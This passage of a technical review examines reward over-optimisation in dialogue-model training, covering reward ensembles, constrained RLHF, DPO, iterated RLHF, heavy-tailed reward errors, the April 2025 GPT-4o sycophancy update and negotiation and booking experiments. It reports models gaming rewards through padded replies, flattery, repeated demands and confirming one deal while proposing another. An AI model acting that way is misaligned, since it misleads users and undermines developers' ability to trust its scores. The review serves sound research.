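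Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can still score unfamiliar replies differently, which warns that a high score may be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

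Suppose all five proxies give one reply a score of 2. Another reply gets 7 from one proxy, which overrates it, and 1 from each of the others. The second reply has the higher mean, 2.2 against 2, but its lowest score is 1, and the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers its score from 2.2 to −0.68. The first reply scores 2 under both cautious methods, so both rank it higher.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's set-up with openly available models. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the preference labels because human labellers disagree at roughly that rate. The table gives their main results for proxies with 44 million parameters.

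| | Single proxy | Cautious ensemble (lowest score or variance penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$, correct labels | Baseline | About 30% higher final gold score |
| Best-of-$n$, 25% wrong labels | Baseline | About 75% higher final gold score |
| KL penalty strength with which PPO avoided over-optimisation, 25% wrong labels | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The cautious ensembles showed no over-optimisation under best-of-$n$ sampling, while the plain mean was over-optimised when labels were wrong. Under PPO, the cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to remove it. That penalty barely lowered the gold score, whereas a single proxy needed a penalty twenty times stronger, which lowered the score considerably. These runs ended after 3,000 steps, so the policy might still have exploited the ensemble with longer training. An ensemble also does not protect against an error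 that all its members share, such as a bias towards longer responses that comes from the common training data.

### Rewards that peak at different times

Dialogue developers often add up several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, argue that no single stopping point suits such a sum, because each reward stops being a useful guide at a different value. Stopping when further increases in one reward begin to do harm may give up remaining gains from another, but continuing to pursue those gains over-optimises the first.

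The tests used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and a GPT-2 model that had to produce the next turn. One reward was METEOR, which compares the wording of the model's reply with that of the human reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of six other automatic metrics replaced human ratings. Three measured overlap with the human reply and three measured diversity.

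When the model trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward value where the score starts to fall that reward's proxy point. The two rewards also interact, so the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. The researchers found this pair by fitting a surface to the evaluation scores from all the runs.

Their method then uses the proxy points as targets, which were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent in the main experiments. Training aims to keep the model as close as possible to the original while holding both rewards at those values. Each reward has a weight that rises while the reward is below its target and falls once the reward is above it. The training objective therefore doesn't favour pushing a reward past its target, and the length of the run matters less.

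The version that held both rewards at their targets had the best evaluation score at the end of training, ahead of PPO with fixed weights, which had the same number of preliminary tuning runs. It also stayed more stable when both methods trained for three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the same evaluation score to set the targets and to judge the outcome, so it was not an independent measure. They also chose its six components to make over-optimisation visible, not to imitate human ratings. The experiment supports the argument about separate peaks better than it supports any claim about better conversation. The method also needs some access to true quality to locate the proxy points, and a developer would need the same information to stop a single-reward run at the right time.

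### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still rises and falls during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use the same preference pairs with different loss functions. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven penalty strengths each, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human ones.

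The win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty, which drifted furthest, peaked after only 25% of the data and then declined as KL divergence grew. A developer who saves a checkpoint only at the end of each epoch would miss the best model in such a run. The smallest models over-optimised almost at once, while the largest did so less, and hardly at all under IPO. Experiments with another model and with conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness showed similar trends.

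Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their curve, so the result supports the rise and fall in win rate more than the particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues then looked for a training statistic that would identify the best checkpoint. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking preference pairs was closely related to the win rate. The likelihood of the preferred replies was more informative. The original model has usually learned to imitate those replies, so the fall in their log-likelihood approximates the forward KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi)$. As the likelihood fell, the win rate first improved and then got worse. Better summaries therefore required some loss of likelihood, and a stopping rule that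 allowed none would have kept the original model.

### Fresh reward models for a changing policy

If a reward model goes wrong because the dialogue model has moved away from its training data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current model's replies and train another reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict for $k$ such rounds, each covering $1/k$ of the total distance:

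$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

In the earlier illustration, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the gain of 1.8 at the same total distance. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round and that the distances can be summed.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a dialogue model of 410 million parameters, with small proxy reward models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. After one round, the gold score collapsed below the original model's level once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

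The starting point for each round mattered a lot. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous round's final model, over-optimisation carried over, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the two models' weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

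These failures do not refute the formula, which divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues gave each round 6,000 PPO steps, enough for the first round to over-optimise on its own. The failures do show that picking a bad checkpoint can do more harm in repeated training than in a single run, since the next round may start from it and inherit its behaviour.

### When limiting drift does not help

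A drift limit rests on the assumption that a model close to the original cannot gain much from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this false for some kinds of error.

Their argument concerns the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the original model's replies get extremely inflated scores. As a value rises, the chance of exceeding it falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average reward by producing a tiny number of replies with enormous scores, without changing its other replies.

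The table shows how much KL divergence results from raising the average reward under two invented score distributions. The chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case. The change in each row raises the average reward by at least 10.

| What the fine-tuned model does | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 in one reply out of 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
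| Scores above 100,000 in one reply out of 10,000 | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the exploit requires less drift from the original model as it becomes rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model can reach any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Its quality is then no better than the original model's, because nearly all of its replies are unchanged. Neither rule would reject it, because its drift is negligible and its mean reward is the highest of any checkpoint. A developer could spot this failure by comparing the median reward with the mean, because the median would hardly have moved.

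The outcome is much better if the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, quality rises without bound as the KL penalty approaches zero, provided quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues raise several good reasons to doubt that the heavy-tailed case describes present dialogue training. The theorem shows that bad models with high reward exist, but not that training finds them. They think reward and KL divergence would more probably grow together, in which case quality might grow too. They are more worried about a hard cap on KL divergence. Under a cap, a model can make its exploits more extreme without any added penalty, and it may sacrifice the quality of ordinary replies to do so.

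They also measured two reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve, and scores for random strings of tokens were mostly consistent with a light tail. A search for high-scoring strings found only ones that would add too little reward to justify the nats required. Producing the best one in 1% of replies would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average reward by roughly 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out better exploits.

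The simplest reply to the theorem is that many dialogue rewards have a maximum, such as a reward of 0 or 1 or a grade from 0 to 5, and so have no extreme values to exploit. Clipping an unbounded score also removes extreme values, but it discards information when the true stakes are extreme, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of an agent that trades shares.

A drift limit is still not sufficient to prevent over-optimisation. Light-tailed reward errors guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are independent of quality, and Gao and colleagues' runs still over-optimised. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the replies with the largest errors also tend to be bad, although OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the two that Kwa and colleagues tested. The first explanation fits the example of length, because extra length both inflates the score and makes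 the reply worse.

### A judge that likes long replies

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) describes a case in which a bounded reward failed in conversation. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce the next turn in DailyDialog. A second copy of the same model judged each reply against what the person had really said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. They kept these two criteria because their correlations with human ratings were above 0.5, and dropped others that agreed poorly with those ratings.

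The judge's score rose steadily during training, and rose further when the model could write out its reasoning before replying, but the human comparisons showed the opposite trend. In these comparisons, two people saw the model's reply beside the real one for 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate reply.

| Training | Judge's score at the end (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of human replies | Win rate against human replies |
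|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | About 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | About 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as their size suggests, held-out perplexity rose from 35 to 81 without reasoning and to about 27,000 with it.

The models had learned to write very long replies, restate details from the conversation, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably so that one of them would match. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned new ones. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use as the judge in training. It could still have scored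 a handful of saved checkpoints, because that takes far fewer calls than training.

Selecting by the judge's score would have kept a checkpoint from near the end of the run. A limit on held-out perplexity would have rejected it, and so would the human raters. Perplexity had an advantage here because it measures something close to the task itself, which was to reply as a person would. Human ratings of intermediate checkpoints would be needed to tell whether the judge's score was a useful guide early on, before the model came to rely on exploits.

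### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-optimisation can also go undetected in a large company's tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

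OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's user forum, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

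Before the release, the signals were mostly good:

- Offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked fine.
- In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was "slightly off".
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically.

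OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said that behaviour problems can block a release even when A/B test results are good.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared because their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, however many users take part. The expert testers, who came closest to an independent measure, were the ones who noticed something wrong. OpenAI published no scores for intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders cannot tell whether stopping the same training earlier would have avoided the problem or whether the mix of rewards was at fault from the start.

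## What dialogue experiments show about trading likelihood for reward

Dialogue researchers have measured how likelihood and reward trade off in tasks from negotiation to customer service. The most useful experiments report task reward, human judgements and a measure of likelihood for the same model, because a gain on one often came with a loss on another.

### Negotiating with a simulator and with people

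After reinforcement learning, Lewis and colleagues' negotiating model did better against the original model, but its perplexity on human test dialogues rose from 5.47 to 5.86. The researchers then had the models negotiate with people, who believed they were talking to other people.

| Model | Score against the original model | Deals reached with the original model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
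|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Original model with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning lowered the model's average score in negotiations with people. When the trained model reached a deal, it earned slightly more than the original model (6.4 versus 6.2), but it reached fewer deals, and a failed negotiation scores zero. It had probably learned to make demands that its training partner accepted but people refused. According to the paper's introduction, agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed supervised ones in negotiations with people. This is true of scores on agreed deals, but not of the average over all negotiations.

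This model would have passed a perplexity limit of 1.2 times the starting value, since its perplexity had risen by only 7%. It would also have passed reward-based selection, because the available reward came from the simulated partner.

In the planning shown in the table, the model drafts 10 candidate messages for each reply, simulates five continuations of the negotiation for each candidate, and sends the one with the highest average score. Planning doesn't change the weights, so it can't change the model's held-out perplexity, even when it changes the model's behaviour. Lewis and colleagues therefore also ranked 2,083 different human messages by how well they fitted each point in the test dialogues. The message the person had actually sent ranked 522nd on average under the original model, 518th after reinforcement learning and 844th with planning. By this measure, planning had moved the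 model away from human behaviour and reinforcement learning had not, although reinforcement learning had raised perplexity.

### Training the plan and leaving the wording alone

In a model that learns word by word, the same weights control what it proposes and how it phrases the proposal. Training the model to ask for more hats can therefore damage its English. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2018) tried to separate the two in the same negotiation task. Their model first picks one of 50 codes, each standing for messages with a similar effect on the negotiation, and then puts that code into words.

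One experiment compared reinforcement learning on all the weights, the same training with supervised updates mixed in, and reinforcement learning on only the part of the model that picks the code. After a search over training settings, the researchers plotted the highest reward among models with perplexity at most $a$, for a range of values of $a$. Training all the weights produced high rewards only when perplexity was poor. Training only the choice of code raised the reward while perplexity stayed close to its starting value.

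Reward and likelihood were only loosely connected even before reinforcement learning. The two-stage model and a similar model without codes had almost the same test perplexity (5.24 and 5.21), but against the same opponent they scored 6.57 and 5.08 out of 10. A developer who compared them only by perplexity would have missed this difference.

Yarats and Lewis then ran 1,415 dialogues in which people talked to one of six models or to another person and rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

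| Partner | Average score | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word model | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word-by-word model, reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Word-by-word model, planning | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Two-stage model | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Two-stage model, reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Two-stage model, planning | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.71 for the word-by-word model and 0.84 for the two-stage model, while the language ratings fell by 0.04 and 0.08. If the dialogues were split evenly, each row is based on about 200 of them. If the ratings also had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of a difference between two rows would be about 0.1, and the falls in language quality would be too small to distinguish from chance.

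These results are much better than in the earlier negotiation experiment, where the same kind of training lowered the score against people. The word-by-word model improved as well, so the two-stage design cannot explain the difference. All the models in the later experiment shared a separate network that worked out the final deal from the conversation. This may have reduced failed agreements, but Yarats and Lewis did not publish agreement rates for the human dialogues. They also did not say what perplexity limit, if any, the models in the human trial had to meet.

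The clearest benefit of training only the choice of code was less repetition. In a separate analysis, a model with all its weights trained and supervised updates mixed in repeated a message word for word in 12% of dialogues, compared with 1% when only the choice of code was trained. A model can do well against a simulator by repeating a demand until the simulator gives in, and each repeated message may be ordinary English.

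Planning earned the highest scores but introduced another fault. Some models would appear to confirm an agreed deal while proposing a different one. Yarats and Lewis saw this only in models that planned, and warn that it would frustrate people. It resembles what Lu and colleagues call functional drift, in which an agent's words and actions no longer match.

### A negotiator with five sentences

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) also separated strategy from wording. Once per turn, their model sets 10 variables, each with 20 possible values, and a second network turns them into a reply. Reinforcement learning changes how the model sets the variables but not the second network. The researchers compared this with ordinary word-level training, which made one supervised update for every four reward updates.

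| Negotiation model | Held-out perplexity | Reward | Deals reached | Different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word-level, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Turn-level, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Turn-level, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The last column counts the different replies each model used across all the test scenarios. After training, the word-level model used only five. It had learned to keep insisting on the hats and balls until the simulated partner gave in. The turn-level model earned nearly as much reward with 202 different replies and several tactics, such as asking about preferences and changing its offer.

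Zhao and colleagues chose the models in this table by their reward in validation negotiations, so the table shows reward-based selection, and by that standard the word-level model wins. They also recorded the perplexity and reward of every checkpoint and plotted

$$R(a) = \max_{t\,:\,\text{PPL}_t < a} r_t,$$

the highest reward available within each perplexity limit $a$. They call this the language-constrained reward curve. On it, the turn-level model reaches strong rewards with a much smaller rise in perplexity, while the word-level model improves only by moving far from human language.

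The right-hand end of the curve, where every checkpoint is within the limit, gives the reward of the checkpoint that reward-based selection would keep. Points further left give the best reward available under a stricter limit. The curve can never fall as $a$ increases, because a looser limit only adds checkpoints to choose from. A run that collapsed late in training could therefore have the same curve as one that ended at its best. The rewards also come from the test negotiations themselves, so the maximum partly reflects luck, more so for runs with more checkpoints.

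The turn-level model's perplexities are estimated by averaging over sampled settings of its variables. Taking the logarithm of such an estimate makes the likelihood look slightly too low on average, and the perplexity too high. Correcting this bias would improve the turn-level model's perplexity, so the bias does not undermine the comparison.

The main weakness is that both models negotiated with the kind of simulated partner they had trained against, not with people. Lewis and colleagues' experiment with human partners showed how misleading that can be. The five-sentence model would almost certainly do badly with people. The turn-level model might do well, but its reward of 7.27 does not establish that.

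The model's state before reinforcement learning also mattered. Zhao and colleagues used a small penalty in supervised training to keep the model's choice of variables varied. Without it, the reward after reinforcement learning reached only 4.23. They suggest that the model's initial choices varied too little for it to find better ones. A developer who chose the starting model by likelihood alone could run into the same problem.

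### Equal success, very different language

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on MultiWoz, a collection of conversations in which people book trains, hotels and restaurants. The model rewrote every reply by the booking agent in a recorded conversation and left the customer's messages unchanged. The reward was the success rate, the share of dialogues in which a script found all the information the customer had requested.

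| MultiWoz model | Held-out perplexity | BLEU | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 3.98 | 18.9 | 61.0% |
| Word-level, after | 17.11 | 1.4 | 79.1% |
| Turn-level, before | 4.05 | 19.1 | 57.4% |
| Turn-level, after | 5.22 | 12.8 | 79.2% |

The two trained models have nearly the same success rate. The word-level model achieved it by writing strings of train numbers, places and days that satisfied the script but made no sense. The turn-level model wrote complete sentences that gave the departure and arrival times and offered to book a ticket. Success rate therefore gives almost no basis for choosing between them, but perplexity and BLEU are both clearly better for the turn-level model.

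Contrary to the paper's claim, the turn-level model did not entirely escape the trade-off. Its BLEU score fell by a third and its perplexity rose by 29%. With a limit of 1.2 times the starting perplexity, the model would have failed on this task but passed on the negotiation task, where its perplexity rose by 15%. So the same percentage limit can be suitable for one task and too strict for another.

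Adding one supervised update for every 100 reward updates in word-level training improved the language but limited the reward. The turn-level model needed no supervised updates during reinforcement learning.

### Open conversation: more laughter and lower ratings

General conversation has no set task, such as reaching a deal or booking a ticket, so *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* based its reward on signs that people were enjoying themselves. The researchers collected 45,179 exchanges between users and more than 40 earlier chatbots. They scored each exchange on eight signals, including laughter and positive sentiment in the user's messages, questions from the bot, and a lack of repetition. The original model was a recurrent network with 76.6 million parameters, trained on casual conversations from Reddit.

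They then recruited 80 people to talk to the bots and rate them from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The last column below shows how much rewarded behaviour, such as laughter, each bot drew from these people, on a standardised scale.

| Bot | Total rating (maximum 35) | Rating for diversity | Rewarded behaviour from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning without a KL term | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
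| Q-learning with a KL term | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| A softer form of Q-learning with a KL term | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The bot in the last row drew the most rewarded behaviour, yet its total rating was 30% below the original model's. The KL term clearly helped. Without it, the bot exploited the reward for asking questions by asking only questions and making every reply as long as possible. But even the better of the two bots trained with the KL term was rated well below the original model. The researchers suspect that the small dataset led the bots to repeat the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with a stronger original model, which scored 18.59, while the best bot trained for reward scored 15.40.

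The researchers in this study chose each bot's checkpoint by chatting with three versions of it, rather than by setting a likelihood limit or ranking the versions by reward. Such chats should catch broken language, but all three versions had already had reward training. If the researchers had included the original model as a fourth candidate and used the ratings from the 80 participants, they would have kept the original.

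The choice of reward made a large difference. Bots trained on a single signal had average total ratings from 12.05, for positive sentiment in the bot's own messages, to 15.48, for avoiding repetition. All of these bots averaged below the original model's 16.03, although the 95% confidence intervals for the original model and the bot trained to avoid repetition largely overlap.

### Persuasion: better perplexity and smaller donations

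*Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) trained a GPT-2 model to persuade people to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. During training, the model generated 10 candidate replies at each turn of a recorded conversation. The human persuader's real reply received 10 points, an acceptable candidate received 2 or 3 depending on whether it used a persuasion strategy, and a repetitive or inconsistent one lost 2. Replies of more than 50 tokens lost 3 points.

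In this run, perplexity on the validation dialogues fell before it rose, which is unusual. It was lowest at the 7th of 35 epochs, each covering a single dialogue, and by then the KL divergence from the original model had reached 12.59. The initial fall is probably due to the high reward for the human reply, which makes the training partly an imitation of people. The final test perplexity was 12.38, against 12.45 for the original model, so a model can move far from its starting point with almost no change in held-out perplexity.

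An earlier version of the reward had failed. Shi and colleagues had trained a classifier to recognise the replies a human expert would choose, and rewarded candidates that it accepted. The classifier matched the expert's choices 79.4% of the time but favoured common sentences, and the dialogue model soon produced only those. The researchers removed the classifier from the reward but kept it for choosing among candidates in live conversations.

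In the human trial, 50 people talked to each system.

| System | Average donation | Share who donated | Persuasiveness (1–5) | Lack of repetition (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $0.33 | 50% | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| Original model, choosing among 10 candidates | $0.62 | 72% | 2.72 | 3.78 |
| After reinforcement learning, choosing among 10 candidates | $0.53 | 61% | 2.98 | 3.50 |

Almost all of the improvement in donations came from choosing among candidates. Adding reinforcement learning raised the persuasiveness rating but lowered the average donation, which the system was meant to raise. The share of people who donated differed by 11 percentage points, but with 50 people per system the standard error is about 9 points, so reinforcement learning may have made no real difference. The trial does not show that the checkpoint with the best validation perplexity persuaded people better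 than the original model.

### Customer service: differences too small to rank

In their customer-service experiments, Sodhi and colleagues rewarded replies that closely matched a human agent's meaning. They state that PPO did better than the supervised model but worse than the decision transformer on all their datasets. Their results support the comparison with the decision transformer, but PPO did not do better than the supervised model on ABCD, a set of retail customer-service conversations.

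| Average reward | ABCD | MultiWoz | TaskMaster-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.276 | 0.130 | 0.446 |
| PPO | 0.274 | 0.147 | 0.452 |
| Decision transformer | 0.314 | 0.176 | 0.465 |

They also varied the strength of PPO's KL penalty. The average reward was 0.259 at a strength of 0.1, 0.274 at 0.2 and 0.279 at 0.4. With a very strong penalty, it returned to the supervised model's 0.276. The PPO result in the main comparison matches the run at 0.2. If they had picked the setting with the highest reward, PPO would have beaten the supervised model on ABCD by 0.003.

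A gap of 0.003 means little. The reward for each reply is 0 or 1, so if the two models replied to separate sets of conversations, each would need about 180,000 replies before that gap was twice its standard error. Using the same conversations for both would reduce that number, but ABCD has only about 10,000 conversations in total.

Human ratings also favoured the decision transformer, which makes its advantage more convincing. Annotators rated 100 replies from each model, on a scale from 1 to 3, for similarity to the real reply and relevance to the conversation. The decision transformer scored 2.36 for similarity and 2.85 for relevance, compared with 1.98 and 2.62 for the supervised model. The reward measured similarity, so relevance is closer to an independent measure. The human evaluation did not include PPO.

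Sodhi and colleagues also report that the gains came without worsening perplexity. They measured response perplexity, which is the perplexity a standard GPT-2 model assigns to the generated replies. For the decision transformer, it stayed at about 36 on ABCD and fell from about 49 to 38 on MultiWoz. Response perplexity can fall just because a model writes less varied text, so these figures show that the replies were predictable to GPT-2 but don't measure how far the model had drifted.

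Training on newly generated replies can help, despite PPO's weak results. When the decision transformer generated new training replies after every epoch, it overtook the version trained on fixed data by the fifth epoch. PPO was also slower, taking 1.95 hours per epoch compared with 1.24 for the decision transformer.

### A reward that fell before the first epoch ended

Unstable training can force researchers to change their selection rule. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* trained a 135-million-parameter model on conversations between children and their carers, then used PPO to improve the model's replies in the child's role. The researchers tried four rewards: word overlap with a larger model's reply, similarity in meaning to that reply, a grade from a language model, and the probability the larger model assigned to the trained model's reply.

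They planned to evaluate every PPO model at the end of its first epoch, which was 13,750 updates long for the first three rewards. With the language model's grades, the reward fell sharply before that point, so they evaluated the checkpoint at 5,000 updates instead. The reward had already begun to decline at around 3,000 updates, so selecting by the highest reward would have meant an even earlier checkpoint. The 5,000-update checkpoint is best understood as a compromise between training long enough and avoiding collapse.

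The test paired each carer's utterance with the child's real answer and an unrelated answer of the same length, and checked which answer each model assigned the higher probability.

| Training | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% |
| PPO, shared words | 62.0% |
| PPO, similar meaning | 61.1% |
| PPO, language model's grade | 60.6% |
| PPO, probability under the larger model | 63.7% |
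| DPO on real answers | 68.4% |
| DPO on generated answers | 64.9% |

All four PPO models did worse than the original. Even the one whose reward rose most clearly, from about 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, chose correctly slightly less often. The larger model wrote its example replies in plausible English, which is not necessarily how children talk. DPO on real answers did best, partly because its training pairs had the same form as the test.

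The early checkpoint had the lowest score, but this does not show that stopping at 5,000 updates was a mistake. A checkpoint from the end of that epoch might have scored even lower. The researchers also reported only one run per reward and had not searched extensively for good training settings.

### Training a more realistic simulated user

Many of the problems above began with a simulated partner that did not behave like a person. In October 2026, Gul, Laban and colleagues trained a language model to play the user (*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*). Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, receives a goal and talks to an assistant for up to five turns. It has to convey everything in the goal while sounding like a real user.

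The original model was the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate real users. GRPO training then rewarded it for covering the goal, sounding natural and ending the conversation at the right time. Conversations with basic faults, such as copying the goal word for word, received zero reward.

Gul and colleagues measured the simulator's performance on validation conversations every 25 updates and used the results to choose a checkpoint. A developer who wants both goal coverage and natural language could keep the most natural checkpoint among those that cover enough of the goal. That would reverse the rule plotted in the negotiation experiments, which takes the highest reward within a perplexity limit. It would suit tasks where adequate performance is clearly defined and human-like language is harder to achieve.

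To score naturalness, they trained a smaller network, called a discriminator, to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. Suppose a perfect discriminator sees equal numbers of both. If $h(y)$ is the probability that real users produce conversation $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the simulator does, the discriminator's estimate that $y$ is real is

$$D(y) = \frac{h(y)}{h(y) + \pi(y)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln \frac{D(y)}{1 - D(y)} = \ln \frac{h(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

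The average of the second expression over the simulator's own conversations is $-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, h)$. A discriminator can therefore estimate how far the model's own output is from human language, whereas held-out perplexity only measures how well the model predicts what people write.

Real discriminators make mistakes that the simulator can exploit. When trained against a fixed discriminator, the simulator earned the full naturalness reward within 75 updates by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 updates on a mix of recent and older conversations. For the final evaluation, they used separate discriminators, including a commercial detector of AI-written text.

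The finished simulator produced valid conversations for 46.2% of goals, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to cover at least 80% of the goal, end properly, contain no basic faults and be classified as human by at least one of three discriminators. Requiring only one discriminator made the naturalness standard fairly lenient, but GPT-5.6-Sol, a far stronger model prompted to act as a user, met it in only 10.2% of conversations, compared with 71.8% for UserLM-2.0.

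A model can still exploit a flawed reward when it trains with a capable simulator. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model in conversations with a patient simulated by DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and averaged a reward model's scores over up to four replies. The model exploited the reward in some of the same ways as a model trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once or turning a question into a list of options.

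Some faults are easier to count directly than to infer from likelihood. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for personalised conversations. Besides KL divergence and entropy, the researchers tracked how often the model committed too early, failed to update its picture of the user, or asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous.

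### What the experiments support together

The case for a likelihood limit is strongest for large changes. When held-out perplexity rose by 57% in negotiation and more than quadrupled in the booking task, the model had clearly learned to exploit its partner or the scoring script. Small changes predicted people's responses poorly. A 7% rise accompanied worse results with human negotiators, and a slight fall accompanied no demonstrable gain in donations. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loose limit that rejects broken models than for a tight limit or for ranking checkpoints by perplexity.

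Evidence supports using reward to choose when to stop training if the reward closely matches what people want and the context comes from real conversations, as in customer service. This method is much less reliable when the model can earn the reward by exploiting a simulated partner. The later negotiation trial shows that training against a simulator can also improve results with people, so a developer has to test each time whether the gains carry over.

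Several of the largest improvements depended little on the choice of checkpoint. Training the plan but not the wording gave high reward at much lower perplexity, and choosing among candidate replies nearly doubled donations without reinforcement learning. A developer facing a severe trade-off between reward and likelihood may gain more from changing the method than from searching the same run for a better stopping point.

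None of these human trials included the most direct test, which would compare two checkpoints from the same run, one chosen by likelihood and the other by reward. Zhao and colleagues come closest. Their curves show which checkpoint each rule would select from the same runs, but they measured the results with a simulator and a script.

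## How the rule decides which method wins, and how to compare methods fairly

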